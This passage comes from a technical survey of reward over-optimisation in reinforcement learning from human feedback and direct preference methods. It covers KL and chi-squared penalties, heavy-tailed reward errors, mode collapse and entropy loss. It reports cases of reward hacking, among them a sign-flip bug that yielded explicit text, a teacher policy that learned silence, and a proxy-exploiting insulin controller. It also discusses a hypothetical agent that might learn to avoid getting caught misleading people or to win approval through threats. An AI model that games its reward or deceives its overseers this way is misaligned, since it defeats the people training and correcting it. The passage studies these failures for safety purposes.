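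The same team also tested *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used an eight-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. At a given KL from the original model, resets gave a higher gold reward than any fixed coefficient they tried. The final win rate was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned fixed penalty. Two policies at the same KL from the original model can therefore differ in true reward depending on how they were trained.

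*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses a gold-model design. Its search for two small models covered KL coefficients from 0 (no penalty) to 0.2, but all the final settings were between 0.005 and 0.1. Gao's equivalence between early stopping and a KL penalty seems to hold for some training set-ups but not others, so a developer can't assume that early stopping will do everything a penalty does.

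### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops rewarding a preferred response once its lead is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

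As the KL divergence grew, win rates first rose and then fell. With weak restraint, most runs of the largest model peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as the KL kept rising. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the KL lower than the other methods did at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

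Gao's reinforcement learning curve fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, which Gao's team used for best-of-n, fit about as well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they can't show which formula is right.

This happens because preference data leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset contains two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. That is true of a policy that gives each 50%, but also of one that gives each the same near-zero probability and puts nearly all the rest on C, which nobody judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability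 towards many unjudged responses without increasing the loss.

Developers can't easily spot over-optimisation from their training logs. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, neither the loss nor the accuracy at predicting preferences tracked the win rate among models of the same size. Models often exploit the reward by writing longer answers, but penalising length only changed the shape of the curve, and the win rate still rose and then fell.

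Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the test with a gold reward model and a three-billion-parameter policy. At β = 0.01, most existing methods peaked after training on 30–40% of the data and then declined. They attribute this to the methods comparing the policy with the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. In DPO, this comparison approximates a KL penalty while the two policies are close. As the policy moves away from the reference, it produces fewer responses like those in the dataset, and the approximation fails.

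Their remedy is importance sampling, which here gives little weight to pairs the policy no longer produces. In practice this worked like early stopping. At β = 0.01 the policy settled at d ≈ 5.5, or about 30 nats, without the use of a test set to decide when to stop. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes humped curves as common in direct methods. Removing the reward model thus removes one source of error but leaves the main one, which is that finite preference data do not determine how good unfamiliar responses are.

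### How far the preference data can take a policy

If finite data are the cause, more data should let the policy move further. Gao's team found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. The MIT paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as the smaller of √K and √(log M).

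The theory treats fine-tuning as a selection problem. Imagine a large pool of responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from the same bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p, independently of the others. The policy sees M comparisons between pairs from the pool and must choose a suitable response. The starting policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The gain Δ of any other policy then satisfies

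$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The parameter p measures overlap between prompts. If it is large, a comparison collected for one prompt is often useful for another.

The proof has two halves, one for each limit. The KL half uses a general inequality, which bounds how much the average of any quantity f can rise when a policy moves away from the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f]\le \mathrm{KL}+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\!\left[e^{f}\right]$$

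Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The starting policy ignores rewards, so R is an ordinary draw from the bell curve and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side reaches its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. The same square root appears in the earlier formula for the optimal policy when rewards follow a bell curve.

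The data half of the formula comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the comparisons yields μ on average. The policy can therefore at best pick the top response from about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N). The 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average response instead. The argument doesn't depend on how developers use the comparisons, so it covers DPO as well as reward models.

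The researchers also show that well-chosen comparisons get close to the upper bound. Comparing every pair in a set of √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and ranks the whole set, so the policy can pick the highest-ranked suitable response. In the limit of large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound, even when the labels are noisy.

The formula implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the usable data. The table shows the ceiling for two assumed values of p:

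| Comparisons | Data limit at p = 0.01 | Greatest gain | Data limit at p = 0.001 | Greatest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |

Each tenfold increase in comparison data adds about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the useful KL budget. At p = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by 20%, and the next tenfold increase raises it by 14%. The ceiling stays the same if a developer buys the extra 90,000 comparisons but keeps the budget at 5.3 nats, or raises the budget to 7.6 nats without new data.

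The formula predicts that true reward levels off, whereas in Gao's curves it falls. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a policy's average true reward equals its average proxy reward, so a budget beyond the data limit neither raises nor lowers true reward. Real proxies can be confidently wrong about responses that the data do not cover, and then the excess budget lowers true reward.

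To test the formula, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they increased the optimisation pressure and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. These are the fits for best-of-n with the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, where R² is the share of variation that a curve explains:

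| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Growth is clearly logarithmic in some form, but the square root is harder to confirm. For the smallest proxy, the test could not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better with noiseless labels, though the R² values for the four-billion-parameter proxy were still only 0.972 or less. Adding enough noise to change a third of the labels weakened the fits a little but did not change the overall pattern.

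These experiments test the height of the peak, but they don't directly test whether the best KL budget grows with ln M, which is the part developers would use. The team also selected or reweighted samples from the starting model instead of training policies. This avoids the KL divergence that PPO adds through changes unrelated to the reward. A data limit of 7.6 nats therefore can't be used directly as a KL budget for PPO, which may need many more nats to make the same improvement.

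The bell curve is also only an approximation. Gold scores had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts the team examined, so very good responses may be rarer than the theory assumes. No one has measured p either, but errors in it have a limited effect, since halving p lowers the data limit by only about 0.7 nats.

The number of comparisons also doesn't reflect the quality of the model trained on them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used 20,000 comparisons to train each of three proxies, built on different base models of similar size. The Qwen proxy predicted 86.6% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. The formula gives all three the same ceiling, but the less accurate proxies will probably mislead a policy sooner.

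## When the penalty fails to keep out catastrophic behaviour

In the three-answer example, a high enough KL coefficient always kept the exploit rare, although sometimes only by keeping the better answer rare too. But the example assumed that the exploit had a modest score, that it was rare under the reference policy, and that a small share of exploits was tolerable. Real systems may satisfy none of these conditions, so even a tight penalty may not prevent every catastrophe.

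### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what a KL penalty can do when a reward model is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. The paper splits the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e⁻ᵃᵗ (with a > 0) as t grows. A normally distributed error has a light tail.

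Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. Let a new policy raise their chance to 0.1% and otherwise copy the reference policy. This adds at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the mean proxy reward, and about 20 in fact, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000. The KL divergence is tiny:

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}}\approx 0.0105\ \text{nats}$$

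Going further into the tail gives the same gain for even less:

| Errors made more common | Chance under the reference policy | New chance | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | about 20 | 0.082 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | about 20 | 0.0105 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | about 20 | 0.00015 |

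Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy reaches any chosen level of proxy reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The result also covers models that write token by token. If the errors in the proxy reward are unrelated to quality, the responses this policy favours are of average quality and the rest are unchanged, so the true reward does not change.

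Raising the KL coefficient β does not help when the tail is heavy. The constant Z in the formula for the target policy is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The team calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result is milder than the name suggests, since it is only that the true reward ends up no better than before training. For a real catastrophe, the high-scoring responses would also have to be harmful, and training would have to find them. A run that samples two million responses will probably never produce one that occurs once in 100 million, unless milder versions of it earn enough reward to move the policy toward it in small steps.

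By contrast, lowering β helps when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The exponential factor in the target policy then splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so the policy selects for true reward exactly as strongly as if the reward model made no errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

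### What the tests of reward models found

To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia, and Starling, which has seven billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly like a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

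Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the mean reward by less than 0.03, the opposite of what happens when rewards are heavy-tailed. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

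These results seem to conflict with the over-optimisation that Gao's team measured, since light tails and independence together should prevent it. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because a policy that seeks out high errors may also produce features that people dislike. They acknowledge that better searches might still find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

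A reward model's errors can mislead a policy even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to middling responses with overestimated quality. Stronger optimisation raises true quality to at most about one standard deviation above average, even though the tails are light.

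Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tailed failure. If no error can exceed 100, producing extreme responses 0.1% of the time adds at most 0.1 to the mean error. The bound has to apply to each response. If developers instead pass the *average* reward through a bounded function, a policy can still get close to the maximum through a few huge errors while keeping its KL divergence near zero.

Bounding the reward can also discard information that matters. A stock-trading agent's real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped returns gets no signal that a ruinous loss is worse than a large one. Bounding a reward model's scores does less harm, because an extreme score is more likely to be a mistake.

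### Improbability and harm

KL divergence is an average over responses, so a small total can hide a large change in one of them. Take a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times. The table shows how common it could become if all of the policy's divergence went into that response:

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible share of the response |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
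| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

Over ten million conversations, a response could appear about 16,000 times instead of ten with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, which would look like almost no training. That increase may be acceptable for an odd turn of phrase but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. An objective that combines average reward with a KL penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases unless the reward does.

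Harmful responses can also be about as likely as harmless ones under the reference policy. For example, an agent's reference policy may assign almost the same probability to a command that deletes a temporary folder as to one that deletes a customer's folder. Switching from the first command to the second then adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

The sign-flip bug that led Ziegler and colleagues' policy to write fluent but sexually explicit text is probably a real case of this failure. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two changes left a working penalty attached to an inverted reward. The team had fine-tuned the reference policy on a collection of books, and explicit passages were probably not very unlikely under it.

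The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt training, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. Labellers would be reacting to what the text says, which a KL penalty does not measure.

### A reference policy that allows too much

Some of these problems would matter less if the reference policy gave every terrible action a probability of exactly zero, since a policy with finite KL divergence from it could then never take those actions. But the reference policy is a language model, which only predicts what people would write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, argues that keeping a policy close to a prediction of trustworthy people's behaviour constrains it much less than keeping it close to their actual behaviour.

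Suppose that a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model of them gives it a probability of 0.5% because it has too little evidence to rule the action out. The model is still a good imitation, with KL(person‖model) of only 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the model has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never would. Training a model to predict human text reduces KL(person‖model) but puts no limit on KL(policy‖person).

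The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward.
3. The two have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour the first.
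4. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator still gives it at least 2⁻ᐩ of the first one's weight, where the exponent is −Δ. A policy can switch to it for a single charge of about 0.69Δ nats.

If the event and the reward are simple to describe, Δ is small. A switch that takes 20 extra bits would add at most about 14 nats over the agent's remaining life, however long. More training data helps only because some simple events that had not happened before occur in it, leaving more complex ones. The complexity of the simplest event that still has not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

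Real language models are not such imitators, so Cohen's team tested whether a similar shortcut appears in practice. Mixtral, an open model, played both a teacher and a student. The team trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive sentiment of each student reply. They could not find a usable fixed KL coefficient, because either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the policy never began to learn. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

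With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, each earning a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral also predicted silence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it kept the double spacing and was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% of those with the 20-nat teacher.

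A budget of 10 nats would allow a policy to select conversations that the base model produces about once in 22,000. The team doubts that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data repeatedly answered remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the base model. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed lowered the divergence per token, but silence became more frequent under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat budget. A low average divergence per token can therefore be misleading.

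The silent teacher is a failure but hardly a catastrophe, and it does not confirm the theorem. The theorem requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence was simple for other reasons. The experiment supports the narrower point that a predictive model is easy to push into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow.

The paper's proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in a set of plausible models of the trusted person. If three models give an action 2%, 1% and 0%, the reference probability is 0%, so a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference can never take that action. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true model is in the set, a KL budget measured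 from this reference policy is at least as strict as one measured from the person's policy.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the underlying imitator, whose requests for help become rare over time, but no one knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. A small ensemble of models might miss the one explanation that would have ruled out a disaster. If the models disagree about everything unfamiliar, the agent can do little without supervision.

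### Charging more for rare responses

Another approach keeps the reference policy and replaces the KL divergence. The *chi-squared divergence* is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the cutoff moves outwards, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 in every row of the table.

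The change alters the target policy. Write κ for the coefficient of a penalty equal to half the chi-squared divergence, and r̄ for the mean reward under the reference policy. With w = 1, and as long as no probability reaches zero, the target is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[1+\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\kappa}\right]$$

Probabilities now grow in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. We can compare the two penalties in the three-answer example at settings that allow the same share of exploits:

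| Penalty | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1.2 | 78.9% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 0.15 |
| Chi-squared, κ = 0.29 | 58.3% | 40.6% | 1.1% | 0.35 |

The better answer is twice as common. With the earlier thresholds, the workable range is κ ≈ 0.28 to 1.32, which is proportionally much wider than the KL range. If the exploit scores 6, no KL coefficient works, but any κ from about 0.46 to 1.33 still works.

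This advantage depends on the better answer already being fairly common. Suppose that a useful behaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses, scores 1 and should rise to 20%. A KL coefficient of about 0.1 allows this, but the chi-squared coefficient κ has to fall to about 0.00005. At that value, an error of 0.001 in the reward difference between two groups of ordinary answers can eliminate one of them. A chi-squared penalty is therefore better suited to making existing good behaviour more common than to bringing out new behaviour.

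Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show what this penalty can guarantee. They start from the correlation ρ between proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Writing Δ for a gain over the reference policy and σ for a standard deviation under it, they prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left[\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right]$$

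In the three-answer example, ρ is about 0.70. The formula guarantees that the chi-squared policy in the table raises the true reward by at least 0.15, and the actual increase is 0.26. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, restates the resulting rule for the penalty's strength, which sets the coefficient of √χ² to σ_proxy√(1 − ρ²).

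The guarantee has three limitations. Developers need to know ρ, but they can only estimate it by measuring the true reward on a sample, which may not include a rare disaster. The reward must also have finite variance, a much weaker condition than a light tail, but one that the errors in the 1/t² example just fail to meet. Finally, the guarantee covers only the average, so a rare response can still do great harm.

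The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but in a long task, small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action in it. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

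The team tested both ideas in five environments, using the best coefficient for each penalty and five random seeds. These are the median true rewards in two of them, a chatbot trained on a reward model and a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin:

| Method | Chatbot | Insulin controller (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
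| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on occupancy | equivalent to actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | equivalent to actions | −47.6 |

For the insulin controller, changing what the penalty compared mattered far more than changing which divergence it used. A small, steady reduction in insulin hardly changes the probability of any one dose but takes the patient's glucose well outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, the chi-squared and KL penalties were both far better than no penalty, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

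Occupancy penalties are harder to compute. The team had to train an additional network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, alternating its updates with the policy's. The network's errors become errors in the penalty, and the theorem does not cover them.

### Chi-squared penalties without a reward model

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio z in the DPO loss with z + ln z and clips extreme values. This corresponds to a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL. If rewards range from 0 to R and the combined penalty has coefficient κ, the target policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most roughly 1 + R/κ. Under KL alone, with coefficient β, the limit is e^(R/β). With R = 10 and both coefficients at 1, those limits are 11 and about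 22,000.

The method comes with a guarantee against over-optimisation. Let ε² be the squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the average probability ratio, relative to the reference policy, of any policy we would like to match. Up to constants, χPO falls short of that policy by at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\kappa C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\kappa}$$

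The second term grows when the penalty is too strong, and the third grows when it is too weak. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy we want to match. For DPO, comparable guarantees depend on how well the data cover *every* policy that training could produce.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why. Suppose a safe response has a reference probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1 in 2,000, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the learned reward may have their values swapped. If so, at a coefficient of 0.05, the KL target puts 96% of its probability on the response with zero true reward. The target under the combined penalty puts about 0.5% on that response and nearly all the rest on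 the safe one.

Huang and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each figure is the average win rate over three seeds:

| Coefficient | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
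| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's main benefit is that a poor setting does much less damage. Part of this benefit comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO kept the policy closer to the reference at the same coefficient. χPO still over-optimised after four passes with a coefficient of 0.05.

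Developers also still have to choose κ, and its best value depends on C and on the true rewards. The researchers say it is unclear how to find that value from data. The constants hidden in the guarantee grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the formula is better for describing how errors scale than for predicting the quality of a particular model.

### Agents that keep learning

All these methods apply during a training phase that ends before release. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes considers a hypothetical brain-like agent that never stops learning. In this agent, one algorithm learns how the world works, and another uses a reward function to adjust what the agent wants.

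The longer the second algorithm runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, a capable agent could learn to want approval by any means, including threats. Developers might therefore stop updating the agent's desires while it keeps learning about the world. But its desires would then rest on concepts such as "human flourishing", whose meaning for the agent shifts as it learns. It might apply those concepts to new situations in ways people would find appalling, with no further reward to correct it. The result would also depend on which desires the agent happened to acquire first.

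Ordinary regularisation, such as early stopping, dropout or weight decay, works when a model learns the intended pattern before the errors. Byrnes doubts that an agent learns desires in this order. "Don't get caught being misleading" may be no more complicated than "don't be misleading", and an agent would probably learn it first, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching the agent misleading them. Early stopping would then preserve the wrong desire.

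Byrnes regards the KL penalty as largely a separate matter because it restrains behaviour, not desires. He also expects that a useful agent of this kind will need to invent strategies unlike anything in its training, and that a tight penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would prevent this. One commenter is more hopeful, pointing out that current language models already use what they have learned from human culture to reason in detail about unusual moral cases. In reply to a similar objection, Byrnes says such cases are not truly new to these models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Neither side has an experiment that could settle the question, since no such agent exists yet.

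## Collapse: lost variety and runs that break down

A policy can also collapse, losing variety or breaking down, without exploiting its reward. Sometimes the policy that maximises the objective is narrow, and sometimes training narrows the policy more than the objective requires. With some rewards, the reward gradient and the KL gradient both shrink towards zero, and the policy stops improving.

### When the best policy is a narrow one

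Suppose that the reference policy gives one correct answer, A, with probability 0.9 and another, B, with probability 0.1. If both earn a reward of 1, the target policy keeps the odds at 9 to 1 whatever the KL coefficient, so lowering β does nothing for B. But if the rewards differ even slightly, β matters a great deal. The table gives B's share of the target policy, with w = 1:

| β | Equal rewards | B scores 0.01 more | A scores 0.01 more |
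|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

Suppose answers A and B are both correct, but the reference model is nine times as likely to give A. The optimal policy makes them equally likely only if B's reward is higher by exactly β ln 9. For a reward difference of 0.01, that means β ≈ 0.0046. As β falls below this value, B increasingly replaces A, even though the difference in reward may be noise in the reward model.

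GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that under common settings the optimal policy is itself narrow, so even a perfect optimiser would lose variety. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to disagree, concluding that the penalty prevents collapse because the optimum provably gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would practically never be sampled.

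GX-Chen's team changes the reward instead of the coefficient. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), looks at the responses in a batch that score above a threshold. It picks the one with the highest probability under the reference policy as an anchor, z, and gives every response y above the threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

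In the example at β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. The bonus exactly offsets B's lower starting probability, so the target policy gives each answer half the time.

To test this, the team rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for writing either 1 or 2. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, the model ended up writing only one number in all but one of the ordinary runs, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, the model wrote both numbers about equally often in many runs.

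The results on realistic tasks were more modest. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative questions and scored it with a reward model not used in training. GRPO scored 1.32, while MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the two policies swapped in the penalty. MARA also gave slightly more distinct answers, but variety in meaning stayed below its starting level under every method. In one drug-design task, MARA found 4% more molecules above a quality threshold, but they fell into 59 structurally distinct groups instead of 67.

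### How training narrows the policy further

The runs that produced only one number probably lost more variety than the optimum required, because the optimum keeps the starting odds between equally rewarded answers and ordinary gradient steps don't. A policy-gradient update raises an answer's *logit*, the raw score behind its probability, in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the correct answers A and B have probabilities of 45% and 5%, and wrong answers make up the other 50%. A and B have the same advantage, but the policy samples A nine times as often, so A's logit rises nine times as fast.

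We can calculate this exactly in a simple model with one logit per answer, no KL penalty and no sampling noise. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, B has fallen from 5% to 1.2%, and the odds of A against B have grown from 9 to 1 to about 81 to 1. With real sampling, B may then stop appearing in the batches, so training would no longer reinforce it.

The same tendency shows up in *entropy*, the average uncertainty of the policy's next token. For a small update that changes each token's logit z by Δz, entropy changes by

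$$\Delta H\approx-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(\ln\pi,\;\Delta z\right)$$

Entropy falls if the update mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Raising the likely token to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the unlikely one to 15% increases it to 0.42. Pretrained models tend to be right when they are confident, so most rewarded tokens are likely ones. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) finds that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy.

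Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, by default without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Within each run, a simple curve linked accuracy R to entropy H:

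$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and peaks at 50% when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues infer that a policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

The curve fits well, but it doesn't show that more entropy would have raised accuracy. In these runs, entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then level off, so a smooth curve can link them even if neither causes the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions the causal link, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested it on models of two sizes. In those tests, the best-performing method changed with model size and metric, and ranking the methods by performance did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy. The 2026 paper concludes that higher entropy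 is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. The covariance formula, however, did correctly predict whether entropy would rise or fall.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes one run that kept its entropy while its accuracy zigzagged, and others in which low entropy came with useful sharpening. It advises developers to check entropy together with validation results.

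Entropy can also rise until a run breaks down. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, trace some of these cases to programs that sample only from the most likely tokens but compute updates as if they had sampled from all of them. Adding a constant to every advantage then reinforces only the likely tokens and lowers entropy, while subtracting a constant raises it. Counting over-length responses as failures instead of leaving them out can also reverse the direction of the drift. In 100-step runs, setting the net advantage to zero only delayed an entropy explosion, but cancelling the estimated entropy drift at every step kept entropy bounded.

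### When the reward and the penalty fade together

To discourage confident errors, developers can give a model 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that maximises its expected score answers when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% at λ = 4.5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can instead teach a model to abstain on every question.

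Let p be the probability that the policy answers, v the logit of that probability, and m the average score for answering. The reward and the two directions of KL divergence then have these gradients:

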